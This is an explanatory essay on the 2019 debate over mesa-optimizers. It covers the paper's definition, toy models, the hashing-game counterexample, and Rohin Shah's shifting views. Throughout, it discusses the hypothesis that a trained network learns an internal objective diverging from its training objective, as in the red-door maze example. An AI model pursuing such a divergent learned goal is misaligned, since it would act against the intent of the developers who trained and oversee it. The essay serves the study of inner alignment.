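# Early doubts that trained neural networks would search for actions that serve a separate, explicit objective

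## What the 2019 definition of a learned optimizer requires

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that searches over options and scores them against an objective represented inside it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in June 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that training might produce such models without anyone intending it, and that the objective inside might differ from the one the developers had trained for. Several researchers who shared the wider worry about advanced AI doubted this account. They expected capable neural networks to rely on learned rules of thumb, or on a mixture of mechanisms in which nobody could identify the goal. This disagreement about what happens inside a network depends heavily on how one reads the paper's definition of a mesa-optimizer.

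### How training selects a policy

A neural network is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers choose a training objective, which is a formula that scores the network's performance, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to improve the score. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how the score would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a small step to improve the score, and repeats this many times. The result is a policy, a rule that determines what the trained system does based on what it observes. For an agent that runs mazes, the policy takes in a picture of the maze and returns a direction to move.

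Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer, since it searches through possible parameter settings for ones that do well. It selects settings by how highly their outputs score, whatever computation produced those outputs, and in principle that computation could include a search of its own. If it does, the trained network is also an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is the mesa-objective. The prefix is meant as the opposite of "meta", since the mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer and a meta-optimizer would be one level above. The term refers to the whole network, considered as an algorithm, rather than to an agent inside it.

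The paper puts the relation between the two levels in a pair of equations:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, π_θ for the policy they produce, O_base for the training objective and O_mesa for the mesa-objective. E is an average over situations, and "argmax" means "the choice that makes this largest". The second equation is an idealization because it assumes that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its objective. O_mesa does not appear in the first equation because training acts on the policy's performance and never directly on the objective that the policy came from.

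A toy example from the paper shows how a mesa-objective can differ from the training objective. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. Agents with the mesa-objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" will earn identical rewards, so training will not favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second agent will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the developers want.

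Hubinger and colleagues point out that a trained model has no mesa-objective if it performs no optimization, so inner alignment, in the strict sense, does not apply to it. Whether the problem arises in the form they described therefore depends on what counts as an optimizer.

### Candidates, scores and a stored objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score well on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". These possibilities may be outputs, plans, strategies or whole policies.

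That sentence sets three requirements, and a system has to meet all of them. First, at some point the system's computation must include several possible actions or plans, including ones it will not carry out. Second, the system must evaluate these candidates, and the evaluation must determine which one it returns. Third, the system must explicitly represent the standard it uses to evaluate them. A system does not meet this last requirement just because an outside observer finds it convenient to describe it as though it had such a standard.

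The last commitment matters most, and because of it the paper defines an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching for ways to do so. Similarly, training optimized an ordinary image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier does not, in general, optimize anything itself. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called this way of defining optimization "very mechanistic". He mentioned one alternative, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which allows us to treat a thing as having goals whenever doing so is a good way to predict it.

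The paper defines a system's behavioral objective as the objective that an ideal observer would infer from watching everything the system does. Every object trivially has one. A bottle cap's behavioral objective might be "score 1 for acting exactly as this bottle cap acts, and 0 otherwise", which is true but useless. Only a mesa-optimizer also has a mesa-objective.

The definition gives no test for whether an objective is "explicitly represented". In a program that a person wrote, one can look for the line that computes the score, but a trained network has only numbers. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer" and that researchers would struggle to tell whether a given network is one. In the comments under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a December 2019 post by Matthew Barnett, one reader asked why an objective encoded in the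 connections of a neural network should not count as explicit. Barnett replied that "explicit" ought to mean that one could extract the content easily. If encoding in the connections is enough, a great many systems could qualify, including the human brain, but if the content must be easy to extract, it is hard to be sure that any large network does.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also flags an assumption in a footnote. Its underlying worry is about systems that push the world in a coherent but unsafe direction, and it assumes that search gives a system enough structure to do that. The footnote treats this assumption as reasonable but leaves open whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for such behavior.

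### Three ways to play tic-tac-toe

A game small enough to hold in the head makes the definition easier to apply. Consider three programs that play tic-tac-toe and never lose.

The simplest design is a lookup table. The game has 5,478 legal positions, and the table lists a move for each one in which it is the program's turn. The program plays by finding the row for the current position and making the move listed there.

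Another program is a short list of rules, applied in order of priority. It completes a line if it can, and otherwise blocks the opponent's line. If it can do neither, it makes two threats at once or stops the opponent from doing so. If none of these rules applies, it takes the center, or a corner if the center is taken, or a side if the corners are taken too. Each rule is a heuristic that ties a kind of situation to a response.

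The remaining program uses minimax, a standard algorithm for two-player games. It simulates every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends. It scores each ending +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and works backward to score the earlier moves, assuming that the opponent will always choose the lowest available score and the program the highest. Then it plays the move with the best score.

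Take this position, with X to move and three squares empty:

```
X | O | X
O | O | .
. | X | .
```

The table's entry for this position is the middle-right square. Under the rule list, X has no line to complete and O needs one more square in the middle row, so X blocks there. Minimax tries all three open squares. Either bottom corner scores −1 because O then completes the middle row, while the middle-right square scores 0 because O's best reply leads to a draw. Minimax therefore also picks the middle-right square.

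All three programs make the same move, and they can be made to agree on every position. Filling the table with minimax's move for each position makes those two programs play identically. The rule list can match them too, given enough extra rules for exceptional positions. An observer then can't tell which program is playing from the moves in any number of tic-tac-toe games. Timing the programs might distinguish them, since minimax does far more work per move, and so might a larger board, for which the table has no entries.

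Under the 2019 definition, only the minimax program is an optimizer. The table does not go through any candidates, and according to the paper, a model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer. The rule list is slightly less clear, because a rule such as "complete a line if possible" involves checking several squares, and one could call those squares candidates. But the program never rates them on a common scale, and no part of it ranks winning above drawing. The preference for winning is spread across what each rule looks for and the order of the rules.

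The designs differ in how easily somebody can change the goal. In the minimax program the objective is three numbers. If somebody swaps the +1 and the −1 and leaves every other line alone, the program plays to lose, assuming that its opponent is now trying to lose as well. In the position above it switches to the bottom-left corner, the only square from which such an opponent cannot force X to complete a line. The table has no corresponding edit, so somebody would have to work out new moves for thousands of positions and write them in. The rule list would need rewriting rule by rule. An objective is separable if one can find it, read it and replace it without changing the machinery that pursues it. If trained networks resembled the minimax program, researchers might hope to do the same with them.

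Tic-tac-toe also shows that the definition does little to predict what training will produce. Hubinger and colleagues use the game as an example of a task that does not require a mesa-optimizer, because simple rules already play it perfectly. The Alignment Newsletter, introducing the paper that month, used the same game to illustrate the opposite outcome. A search through programs for a good player first finds heuristics, such as taking the center, but may eventually find minimax, which is an optimizer like the search that found it. Both remarks are correct, and the argument of the following year was over which is the better guide to large networks on hard tasks.

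### The newsletter and the order of the exchanges

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, started the newsletter in April 2018. Each issue summarized recent papers and forum posts on AI alignment, and many of the summaries included a separately labeled opinion, usually Shah's. Shah wrote most of the newsletter, but other people contributed. It had eight active summarizers in September 2019, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

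The *Alignment Newsletter* had a small readership, but Shah believed it included nearly everyone working in AI safety. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he reported 889 subscribers and estimated that only 100 to 200 of them could be researchers in the field. He worried a little that a belief might become common simply because it had appeared in the newsletter. By the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, the list had grown to 2,443, and Shah acknowledged choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. The newsletter is therefore good evidence of what Shah thought and what his colleagues were reading, but weaker evidence of what the field believed.

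Shah initially thought mesa-optimizers were "quite likely" if anyone built artificial general intelligence, as he wrote in the Alignment Newsletter of 24 June 2019. He thought gradient descent was a relatively weak optimizer, so a system that powerful would probably have to contain a stronger, learned one. His greatest worry about existential risk from AI was a misaligned mesa-optimizer, though he complained that the field lacked a good definition of optimization.

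The main exchanges took a little over fourteen months. The paper first appeared as a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, beginning on 31 May 2019. Abram Demski responded on 2 June with *Selection vs Control*, questioning the decision to cover only one of two kinds of optimization. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper, published *Two Senses of Optimizer* on 21 August. Barnett challenged the term on 14 December and published a sequel, *Malign generalization without internal search*, on 12 January 2020. Alex Flint contributed *The ground of optimization* and *Search versus design*, which LessWrong's *Optimization* index dates to 20 June and 16 August 2020. Demski returned to the subject on 18 August with *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*.

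Hubinger and his co-authors thought that training on sufficiently varied tasks, with pressure toward compact solutions, would favor models that search for actions under an explicit objective. Barnett and Shah, who had changed his mind by the end of 2019, expected powerful systems to consist of heuristics or a mix of mechanisms, possibly including some search, but without a single separable goal that the whole system serves. Others, including one of the paper's authors in the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, preferred to keep talking about a system's goals, and how they might differ from the training objective, without committing to any particular mechanism.

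## The case that varied tasks call for learned search

Hubinger and his co-authors thought that whether training produced an optimizer depended largely on the task. If a system has to cope with a great many different situations, training cannot prepare a good response to each one in advance, and the most successful networks will be those that work out what to do on the spot. The fullest discussion of this argument is under Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second post in their LessWrong series, where readers attacked several of its steps and the authors answered some of them. (The authors also had a separate argument, that a search is a compact way to store a complicated policy.)

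### Optimizing in training or at run time

Doing well at a task means selecting one of the few good policies from an enormous number of bad ones. Hubinger and colleagues call the amount of selection an optimizer does its optimization power. They measure it in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies, so ten bits narrow 1,024 policies to one. They suppose that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, because with fewer, some of the remaining policies would still fall short.

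One reader asked how to count the bits supplied by gradient descent, which does not literally halve anything. Another commenter suggested working backward from the result, using the share of all possible parameter settings that do at least as well as the trained network. If that share is one in 1,024, training supplied ten bits. The commenter admitted that comparing the "sizes" of infinite, continuous spaces this way is not strictly legitimate, so the unit is better for bookkeeping than for measuring real networks.

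The base optimizer can supply the bits during training, by tuning the policy until its responses are good, or the trained network can supply them at run time, by comparing possible actions in the situation it faces. Similarly, a taxi firm can drill its drivers on every route until the turns are automatic, or it can teach them to plan a route from a map. Drilling takes work for each route, while map-reading takes a fixed amount of work to teach and then some effort on every trip.

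Planning at run time has two advantages when situations vary a lot. The network only has to find a good action for the current situation, whereas training has to find heuristics that will work in any situation that might arise. The network can also adapt to a new situation immediately, while training can only correct the policy after the network has acted.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Plants rely on responses that natural selection tuned directly, and these have to be simple because selection's optimization is spread across so many environments. Animals with nervous systems can do some optimizing themselves, using information about their immediate surroundings, and humans do enough of it to manage in places their ancestors never saw. Hubinger and colleagues call this an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny, but also something of an existence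 proof. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger warned that people who think too much about humans can forget that humans are not machine-learning models.

### The toy model

The paper turns the argument into a small piece of algebra. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend. It can use some of them to build a searcher into the network, and a searcher that contributes x bits at run time costs f(x) bits to build. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, and since no two situations share a policy, each situation gets only (P − f(x))/N of them. The searcher gives its full x bits to whichever situation comes up. The total for each situation is therefore

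(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training selects the x that makes this total largest, subject to f(x) being no more than P.

An extra bit of search takes f′(x) bits of training, where f′(x) is the slope of f(x), the training needed to build x bits of search. Those bits would otherwise have added f′(x)/N to each situation. A stronger searcher is therefore worth building while f′(x) is less than N, and the best x is where the two are equal. The paper leaves f unspecified. If, for example, f(x) = x² and P = 1000, the slope is 2x and the best x is N/2, until the 1000 bits run out.

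| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Cost of the searcher | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 999.75 | 1000.25 | 1000 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 1000 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With one kind of situation, search is practically worthless. With 20, it adds a tenth to the total. With 100, the formula N/2 gives 50 bits of search, but building that would take 2,500 bits, which is more than P allows. All the available bits therefore go into the searcher, and the network ends up with roughly three times what tuning alone could give it.

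The authors wrote that x comes to "dominate" the tuning term as N increases, and a reader questioned the word. One of the authors replied that it referred only to the limit: for any fixed x, the total tends to x as N goes to infinity, because the tuning term shrinks to nothing. This is correct, but a larger share for search doesn't guarantee that the total is enough. In the table, performance in each situation falls steeply as variety increases, with or without search. If a task required 50 bits in each of 100 situations, a training budget of 1,000 bits would be too small either way, since tuning alone would need 5,000 and a network with a searcher would need 2,500.

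The algebra also partly supports the skeptics. If N stays at 20 and the training budget rises from 1,000 bits to 100,000, the best searcher still has 10 bits, because P does not appear in the condition that fixes x. The total is now 5,005 bits, compared with 5,000 without search. More training on the same range of situations therefore makes search matter less, so the case for mesa-optimizers requires variety to grow along with training.

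### Objections to its assumptions

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. One commenter thought that more tasks might instead push training away from learned search, since a wider range of tasks gives training more opportunities to reuse what it has learned. The commenter's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which did well at many tasks with a single policy of predicting the next piece of text. If 20 kinds of situation fall into four families, and one policy serves each family, then the number to use in the formula is four. The best x drops from 10 to 2, and search adds one bit to a total of 250.

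The authors partly anticipate this in a footnote, where they concede that N is vague because an environment can be divided into situations at several levels. For instance, an environment's broad features might always be the same while its details are completely random. They suggest holding N constant at every level except one and asking what happens as variety increases at that level. This makes the model coherent, but it doesn't settle how much of the variety in a realistic task is the kind that a shared policy can't handle.

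A different objection concerned what the searcher requires. In the model, f(x) is independent of the environment because optimization is assumed to be a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter called this "blatantly false" unless only things like AIXI count as optimizers. AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis and could not run on any real computer, and humans would not qualify as optimizers by that standard. A practical searcher has to encode what training has already discovered about the domain, or it will repeat that work. Computer science has many examples of this kind of built-in knowledge. Finding the longest path through a network is very hard in general but easy if the connections all run one way and never form a loop, so a program can be fast if its designer builds in that fact.

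One of the authors agreed that the cost varies with the environment and that the footnote should not say otherwise. The published paper claims only that the cost is "relatively independent" of the environment. The author suspected that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they need, and much less in how hard it is to optimize in them. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the discussion ended without agreement.

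The conclusion depends on who is right. Suppose the bits needed to build the searcher rise in proportion to the number of situations, so that f(x) = Nx²/20, which matches the earlier formula at N = 20. The best x is then 10 for up to 200 kinds of situation, after which the budget forces it down. At N = 100 the total is 15 bits instead of 31.6. Search still helps, since tuning alone gives 10 bits, but more variety no longer pushes training toward stronger searchers.

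The formula also counts a bit of search as equal to a bit of tuning. Another comment pointed out that search generalizes well only if the system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. A network with a poor model of its surroundings could search extensively and choose an action that is good only according to its mistaken predictions.

Finally, x cannot exceed what the network has time to compute, and the authors acknowledge this in another footnote. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a LessWrong post of August 2022, emphasizes this limit. It argues that the case for search is far weaker when every candidate program has the same fixed amount of computation, as in most deep learning, because a program that uses computation to compare options has less left for anything else.

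### Could training do the work in advance?

Hubinger gave a version of the argument without the algebra. If any reasonably fast way of approximating the best policy has to perform a certain operation on the situation at hand, then either the network or gradient descent must perform it. Gradient descent updates the network on a situation only after the network has acted, which is too late, so the network must perform the operation itself.

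Co-author Vladimir Mikulik wrote in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies* that he was not convinced timing was the fundamental reason. Engineers can choose to update a network after every observation, and Mikulik expected networks trained this way on a suitable family of tasks to learn how to learn anyway. Hubinger answered that feedback on an action still arrives after the action. He gave the example of a language model, which has to work out from the prompt what a person is trying to do before it can predict what they will say next. Mikulik accepted the example and imagined a future model that is given new mathematical definitions and has to write original proofs with them.

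New situations do seem to require some computation at run time, since a fixed list of memorized answers won't cover them. But the argument applies to any computation a task needs, not just to comparing candidates under a stored objective. A pocket calculator works out each new sum when someone types it in, without comparing alternative answers. The case for a mesa-optimizer therefore needs a further reason to think that the task demands search.

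### Other conditions

Even if a searcher would be the best policy, training may not find it. Gradient descent needs a path of gradual improvement from its starting point to the searcher. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. They note that optimization algorithms are complex, so a large part of one might have to be in place before it helps at all.

The toy model can show the effect of this. Suppose the first 100 bits used for a searcher bring no benefit, so that f(x) = 100 + x². At N = 20, the best searcher now only matches pure tuning, at 50 bits each. The searcher does better when tasks are more varied than that, but a process that only takes steps that help might never get past the first 100 bits to reach it.

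The authors also thought that a network able to represent a wide range of procedures was more likely to contain a search. They first called this ability "algorithmic range", but changed the term in the paper to the more familiar "model capacity" after a commenter asked how it differed from existing terms. The same commenter noted that a model can have plenty of capacity but a narrow algorithmic range, as with a large enough table, which can only look things up.

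Memory should also favor search, because a network that can store intermediate results can work on a problem for longer. The simplest case is a recurrent network, which passes information from one time step to the next. Hubinger told AXRP that the closest existing research was OpenAI's RL², which trained a system across many environments so that it learned to figure out each new environment as it went. He could not say whether the system was actually searching.

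Having people in the task might also matter, because people often act as optimizers and a system that predicts them has to reason about optimization. The paper suggests that the system could reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. One commenter objected that this argument fails for other abilities. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't thereby photosynthesize, and even the machinery for abstract reasoning about arithmetic is probably not the machinery for doing sums. Another commenter thought that a policy that uses an optimizer to predict people contains an optimizer but is not itself one. An author replied that if the machinery is internal and learned, the system can use it for any purpose.

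Mikulik thought the passage conflated two ideas. A system might model people as a source of information, or it might become a humanlike reasoner with humanlike goals because that is a good way to reproduce what people do. Imitation itself would produce a mesa-optimizer only in the second case. When Shah asked whether that case applied only to systems trained to predict human behavior, Mikulik agreed that it probably did not apply to most objectives. He found it more plausible for distinctly human tasks such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction, and he called the argument "pretty speculative", even by the standards of the series.

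If these conditions encourage learned search, developers might discourage it by changing them. The paper suggests restricting each system to a narrow task and combining many such systems to provide a range of services. It also suggests building a search into the program by hand, so that training is less likely to produce another. Mikulik thought this would also give programmers more access to the objective and more control over it. But Hubinger pointed out on AXRP that a network might still learn its own search if the built-in one was the wrong kind for the problem.

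### What the authors expected of existing networks

The paper does not claim that the networks of 2019 were mesa-optimizers. Developers spent vastly more computation on training most models than on running them, so it seemed better for training to do most of the optimizing. The likely result was "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics rather than a mesa-optimizer." The paper gives theoretical considerations instead of examples because its authors expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems.

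In August 2019, Shah gave a forecast to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. According to the group's *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence within two decades at about 50%, and the chance that it would come from essentially current techniques at 30 to 40%. If both happened, he thought it about 70% likely that the system would be a mesa-optimizer. He imagined training on a huge variety of tasks, and his reason was again the weakness of gradient descent.

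In February 2021 Hubinger still guessed that most trained systems did not have this structure, though he stressed that he had "no idea". He expected more computation at run time to make it more likely. He thought OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly a professional level, probably lacked it. The system behaved as though it was trying to win, but he suspected that internally it was mostly a collection of heuristics, with perhaps a little search. Mikulik had said that he expected more complicated policies to need some kind of search, but he was unsure whether the evidence supported this, since OpenAI Five did well in a fairly complex domain with no search built into its design.

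## The case that networks learn heuristics with no separate objective

Rohin Shah set out most of his doubts in June 2019, in the comments under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. He accepted that training could produce very capable systems, but questioned whether they would need to search and whether they would contain a single objective for a search to serve. These doubts are separate because a network could pursue a stored objective without comparing candidate actions. It could also compare candidates in part of its computation without having one goal that governs everything it does.

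### Chess, Dota and StarCraft

In that post, Hubinger and colleagues had pointed to board games as tasks where tuning a network in advance stops being enough. Their example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A hand-written routine, Monte Carlo tree search, then explores many of the suggested lines of play and picks the move with the best results. Because the search did not come from training, AlphaZero is not a mesa-optimizer. But Hubinger and colleagues thought that if an ordinary network could be trained to play chess well without such a routine, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search".

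Shah was fairly sure that AlphaZero would still play very well with its tree search switched off after training, and he was willing to bet that its play without search would keep improving with a larger network and more training. He also pointed out that a network with unlimited time and space could store the best move for every chess position. The authors added a footnote limiting their claim to reasonable amounts of computation, but Shah still disagreed. Given all the computing resources in the world at that time, he expected training to produce "a very large bundle of learned heuristics that plays chess well". Adding a small hand-written search would always make the bundle stronger, so he expected the best player at any level of computation to combine the two. On this view, search is useful, but programmers can supply it, so it doesn't have to emerge from training.

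One of the authors replied that AlphaZero's network alone played at about the level of an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman. The author suspected that the network was already doing some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. The author saw the disagreement as one of degree, in which heuristics do well and each addition of optimization improves performance. Shah said he was making a stronger claim, that "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance. He thought that if the current network did contain something like a tree search, a larger network given the same training probably would not.

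This is a bold prediction, and researchers have since looked inside chess networks for signs of look-ahead. A later forum commenter complained that "it's all just a stack of heuristics" explains nothing because it is compatible with anything a network does, but a claim about what happens to search as networks grow could turn out false. The paper's toy model partly supports Shah, since extra training on a fixed range of situations shrinks the searcher's share, but nothing in the model makes that share disappear.

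Shah, the commenter who had objected that search depends on knowing one's options, their consequences and their worth, had another explanation for AlphaZero's success with search. The rules of chess specify the options and their consequences exactly, so AlphaZero has a perfect simulator. Shah thought it unclear how well AlphaZero would do if it also had to learn the rules. He saw the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft as that harder case. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 and DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft, both without a hard-coded tree search, and training apparently did most of the optimizing. He allowed that both systems might contain mesa-optimizers that nobody could detect because the networks were opaque.

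DeepMind's MuZero program, announced in November 2019, learned its own model of each board game instead of being given the rules. It matched AlphaZero when a hand-written search ran on that model. Search can therefore work with a learned model, at least in board games, but MuZero is no evidence that a network would also learn to search.

Shah also argued, as another researcher later quoted him, that "search is computationally inefficient relative to heuristics" and that developers would be selecting very hard for efficiency. One commenter found this ironic in retrospect because of OpenAI's o-series, models that work through a problem at length before answering. The o-series suggests that developers will use a lot of computation at run time if it improves the answers. But those models do much of that work in text they write step by step, so their success is weak evidence about whether a search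 takes place inside the network between one word and the next.

### A game that rules of thumb cannot play

A commenter answered the claim about "just heuristics" with an invented game. It uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit string called a hash. Changing one letter of the text scrambles the hash, and no published method can predict even one bit of it with less computation than running the function. The game starts with an empty string. Two players take turns adding either A or B to the end, and after every turn the game replaces the string with its hash. Player 1 wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns.

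Ten choices between two letters lead to 1,024 possible final strings, and a player cannot tell by looking at a position which ones are wins. To be sure of the best opening move, a player has to compute all 2,046 hashes along the possible lines of play and work backward from the endings, as minimax does. Shah conceded the point. He wrote that he had meant his claim to cover "realistic" tasks, which he did not yet know how to define.

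He may have conceded too quickly, because the two-player game always begins with the same empty string. It has only 1,023 positions in which a player must move, fewer than tic-tac-toe, and a network could memorize a letter for each. The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string. This is a better counterexample because there are too many starting strings to memorize.

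In the one-player game, a little search greatly helps a player who can compute the hash. Suppose the bits behave like fair coin tosses. A player who never looks ahead wins half the time. A player who works out both possible results before the last turn wins 75% of the time, because both are losses only one time in four. Searching from two turns before the end gives the player four final strings to choose from and raises the win rate to 94%. Searching from three turns before the end raises it to 99.6%.

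When Shah reread the thread, he was no longer certain that a network could not learn the one-player version. He thought it could memorize the answers in the limit, and he would not have been surprised if it got some accuracy without memorizing them. The second possibility seems doubtful, because a network that reliably won more than half its games without memorizing answers or computing hashes would have found a weakness in SHA-256.

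The game establishes that some tasks require search, but the need to compute hashes also makes it weak evidence about whether training would produce a network that searches. Gradient descent relies on gradual improvement, and a network that has learned half the steps of SHA-256 will predict the first bit no better than one that has learned none. Training would therefore probably leave the network guessing, even though a searcher would play almost perfectly.

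The hashing game is also an extreme task. In the toy model, every situation needs a completely distinct policy, and the game comes about as close to that as a game can, because nothing a player learns from one string helps with the next. Most tasks that people care about have regularities that heuristics can exploit, which is presumably what Shah meant by "realistic". But he never said which tasks count as realistic, so he could call any task unrealistic once it turned out to need search.

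### Trial and error

The commenter suggested machine learning itself as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. Shah replied that humans and networks trained to pick up new tasks quickly both learn reasonably well without search, though he added that this depended on how loosely one defined "search".

A parent in the thread disagreed about humans, because the way a child solved logic puzzles looked to the parent very much like Monte Carlo tree search. When the child started a new game, she used a lot of random trial and error and backed up whenever she got stuck. She did this on the physical board, while the parent often did it mentally. As her intuition improved, she recognized solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw the puzzle. When the puzzles got harder or changed in a way her intuition did not cover, she went back to trial and error.

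Shah agreed that someone who knows a game's rules can simulate possible actions and their consequences, and that this seems like search. But he wrote that people usually have no good model of the system they are dealing with, and then they need something else.

Both points seem right, and they concern different stages of learning. The child searched exactly when she had no heuristic that applied, which is what Hubinger and colleagues would predict for new situations. She could search because the puzzle had clear rules, the board showed the result of every move, and she could undo a move without losing anything. A person choosing a career can't see the result of each option that way. The example shows that a capable learner can switch between searching and relying on intuition, so people may not fit neatly into either "a searcher" or "a bundle of heuristics". It doesn't show how often a powerful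 system would face situations enough like puzzles for search to work.

The two also disagreed about whether training algorithms search. Shah was thinking of supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers, and following a gradient toward those answers did not look like search to him. The parent asked about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. Shah accepted that this looks like search if rewards are rare, but doubted that such training would get very far. If rewards are frequent, or if the system has demonstrations, he thought training was more like following someone's instructions faithfully.

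Shah conceded that standard learning algorithms, though they may not search, are not just a bag of heuristics either. He wrote that they have "a clearly delineated objective" and so fit the mesa-optimization story well enough. If so, a network could contain a learned process resembling gradient descent that works toward a stored objective, and the worries raised in the paper about that objective would still apply. Doubts about search are therefore not enough to rule out a mesa-objective, and Shah needed a different claim to do so.

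### "Two clean parts"

Asked what would follow if heuristics were enough, Shah answered that training might well create systems with broad capabilities, which they could use in areas where they had little experience, but that these systems would not consist of "two clean parts (mesa objective + capabilities)". Such a system would therefore have no single obvious objective to pursue in situations unlike those it trained on. He wasn't sure what would happen then, but he thought this undercut the story Hubinger and colleagues had told.

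In the paper's version of the earlier maze example, the agent finishes training with an objective, either "reach a door" or "reach something red", which determines where it goes when the doors are blue. Now suppose the agent has learned only a collection of rules, such as turning toward red patches, slowing down near rectangles and following the left wall when nothing stands out. In the training mazes, these rules all lead to the door. In a maze with blue doors and red boxes, they conflict, and the agent's route depends on which rule is strongest at each corner. There may be no answer to whether its real goal is doors or red things, because nothing in training required it to have one goal rather than the other.

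Asked for an actual example, Shah gave humans. He wrote that people do not seem to optimize for one objective. Even members of a community that thinks a great deal about goals tend to be uncertain what their own are, and most other people don't think about theirs at all. People also do many things that look like changing their objective. For example, someone might want a family at first, then realize that a life of public service would be more fulfilling.

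That last example gives no reason to believe that the brain itself stores and applies a separate standard, as the strict definition requires, even if the person switches because public service is more fulfilling. One could object that fulfillment was the objective all along, and that family and public service were only ways of reaching it. But an observer can nearly always name something general enough to cover both the old plan and the new one, much as an observer can give a bottle cap an objective by describing what it does.

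Humans are only one case, and evolution produced them by a different process. Shah suspected that a mixed system would be more efficient than a cleanly divided one, but he was unsure, and his main reason was that humans and animals do not seem to divide cleanly. He also thought machines might differ, because developers would quite plausibly use methods that are easier to interpret than evolution, which would push toward a clean separation. He did not know whether separation would be safer. The parent worried that a system as messy as a person might follow rules for years and then "change its mind", like someone who reads something on the Internet and suddenly decides to become strategic. Shah answered that he was forecasting what such systems would be like, and that they could be either more or less dangerous than those in the paper.

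Shah explained his forecast further in the AI Impacts interview on 6 August 2019. He said many classic arguments about AI risk imagine a powerful general intelligence that can be given any objective, and that causes disaster if given the wrong one. Current systems did not seem to him to work like that. He said gradient descent gives a network many heuristics that tend to go with high reward, and the network then executes them without searching for the actions that would earn the most reward. Shah compared this to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, that humans are "adaptation executors" rather than maximizers of evolutionary fitness.

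Shah began this part of the interview by saying that his points were getting "more and more sketchy", and he called his view an intuition. He connected it to an old dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who saw intelligence as a conglomerate of task-specific heuristics with no neat formal core. Shah placed himself much closer to Hanson, though not exactly on his side. When the interviewers asked what the disagreement depended on, he said that this had been very hard to find out, and he predicted that more conversations would not help much. His evidence was how people seem to behave and how the reinforcement learning systems of 2019 seemed to work, neither of which involved looking inside a network to see whether its goal was stored separately.

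A network might also optimize without a separate module for doing so. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a later forum post, agrees with Shah that nobody should expect a distinct optimizing part, at least in transformers, the design behind most language models, or in the convolutional networks common in image recognition. But it concludes that such networks can already do mesa-optimization "in a very messy and distributed fashion", and that this ability will improve gradually as models become more powerful. Researchers looking for it should expect to find heuristics and search mixed together. If this is right, Shah's prediction about structure and the paper's prediction about optimization could both be correct. The 2019 definition does not settle whether a goal spread through such a mixture counts as "explicitly represented".

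### What Shah doubted, and what he did not

Shah's statements from these months can look contradictory. In June 2019 he told readers of the Alignment Newsletter that misaligned mesa-optimizers were his chief worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI). By December he was calling such systems very unlikely. In June 2020 he seemed to have returned to his earlier view.

| Date | Setting | Shah's view of mesa-optimizers |
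|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Comments under the paper's second post | Heuristics may be enough, and there may be no single mesa-objective |
| 24 June 2019 | Alignment Newsletter | "Quite likely", given AGI |
| 6 August 2019 | AI Impacts | About 70% likely, given early AGI from current techniques |
| December 2019 | Comment on Matthew Barnett's post about the term | "Very unlikely" that most powerful systems will fit the paper's definition |
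| 21 June 2020 | Comment on Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* | AGI from deep learning implies mesa-optimization |

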